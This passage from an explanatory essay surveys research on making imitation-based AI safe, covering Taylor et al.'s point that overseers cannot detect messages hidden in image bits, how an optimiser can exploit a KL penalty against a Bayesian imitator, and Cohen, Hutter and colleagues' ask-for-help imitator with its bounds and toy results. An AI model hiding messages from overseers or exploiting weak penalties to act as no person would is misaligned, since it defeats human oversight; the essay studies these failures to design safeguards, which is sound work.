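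A discriminator that is more capable than the policy overall may still miss differences that matter, because some are much easier to produce than to detect. Taylor and colleagues make this point about human overseers. A simple system can plagiarise a novel and disguise the copying, and a much cleverer reader may not notice. A system can also hide encrypted messages in the least significant bits of cat pictures. Without the key, an overseer can't distinguish these bits from random ones, however intelligent it is.

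One proposed solution is to let the discriminator examine the policy's internal calculations. If those calculations contained a plan that no person would follow, a discriminator at least as capable as the policy might detect it, even if the resulting actions looked harmless. This would require the discriminator to interpret the calculations and to have learned what to look for from people, whose own internal calculations nobody can record.

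Recovering a reward offers the least protection if a machine then maximises it instead of sampling from it, because the machine pursues the inferred aim beyond anything the demonstrator did. Taylor and colleagues doubt that inverse reinforcement learning will scale safely, because it assumes that people are optimising a reward, although they are often irrational or ill-informed.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and train to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to restrict such agents. A machine that maximises a recovered reward over a long horizon is one of these agents, even though it learned its aim from demonstrations, so their reassurance about imitators doesn't apply to it.

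The safety ranking can be different for everyday accidents. At the roundabout, GAIL crashed less often than the clone. Cloning doesn't train a model on the later consequences of its actions, which makes long-term scheming less likely but also means the clone isn't taught to avoid a crash three seconds ahead.

### Optimising close to an imitator

Many systems combine imitation with optimisation. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from this imitator. The penalty is usually the reverse KL divergence between the optimised policy and the imitator. Developers hope the optimised policy will improve on human behaviour without doing anything too strange.

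Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that penalising an optimiser for departing from an imitator is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, one that averages over many possible models of the person. Because such a predictor is uncertain about the person, in an unfamiliar situation it may give a probability of 0.1% to an action that the person would never take. The penalty for that action is then log 1,000, or 6.9, whereas measured against the actual person it would be infinite. An optimiser will take the action despite the penalty of 6.9 if it brings enough reward.

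The paper's remedy is to replace the predictor with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. According to a summary of the paper, exact versions of this imitator still take too much computation to be practical.

### Asking before acting

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe how such an imitator would work. It has a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and repeats these steps:

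1. Update the probabilities using the actions that the demonstrator has taken so far.
2. Rank the models. Keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use the remainder as the probability of asking the demonstrator to act instead.

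Suppose the machine has kept two models of the courier at a junction. One turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other turns each way 50% of the time. For each turn, the machine uses the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it turns left by itself 50% of the time and right 30%. It asks the courier the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the two models is correct, the machine never makes either turn by itself more often than he would, so it never does by itself anything that he would never do.

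This would also help with Krueger's problem. Suppose one of the kept models is an unlimited planner that has matched the person so far. When the planner chooses an action the person wouldn't, the correct model gives that action a probability of zero. The machine then can't take the action by itself, and the disagreement makes it more likely to ask the person.

The guarantee doesn't require the world to restart after a mistake, as it does for a learner that gets a new car after each crash. Let w be the prior probability of the correct model and |A| the number of available actions. The correct model stays among those kept for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and requests for help become rarer because

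the expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the correct model has at least a 99% chance of always staying in the set, and the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The theorem would therefore allow the machine to ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and don't know whether a better limit is possible.

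Their toy example did much better. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. Clients needed recommendations on only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client quit, although each would have done so given clear evidence that the recommendations followed the wrong pattern.

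Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge, it is unlikely with the imitator in charge. Their upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing the event falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, but it applies however bad the event is. The proof assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond in the same way whether the machine or the person chose an action. Clients who resent dealing with a machine would break this assumption.

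The most demanding assumption is that the list contains an exactly correct model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. If the correct model is missing, the remaining models may all predict the same mistake, and the machine will then make it without asking.

Later work replaces the list of models with other assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that the learner can apply a mentor's advice to similar situations. It proves that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking on a substantial share of steps or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if ordinary methods could learn the mentor's type of policy when catastrophes aren't possible, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible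 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also maximise a reward. They mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Such a learner can be an optimiser and still depend on a person where mistakes would be irreversible, provided it can recognise unfamiliar situations.
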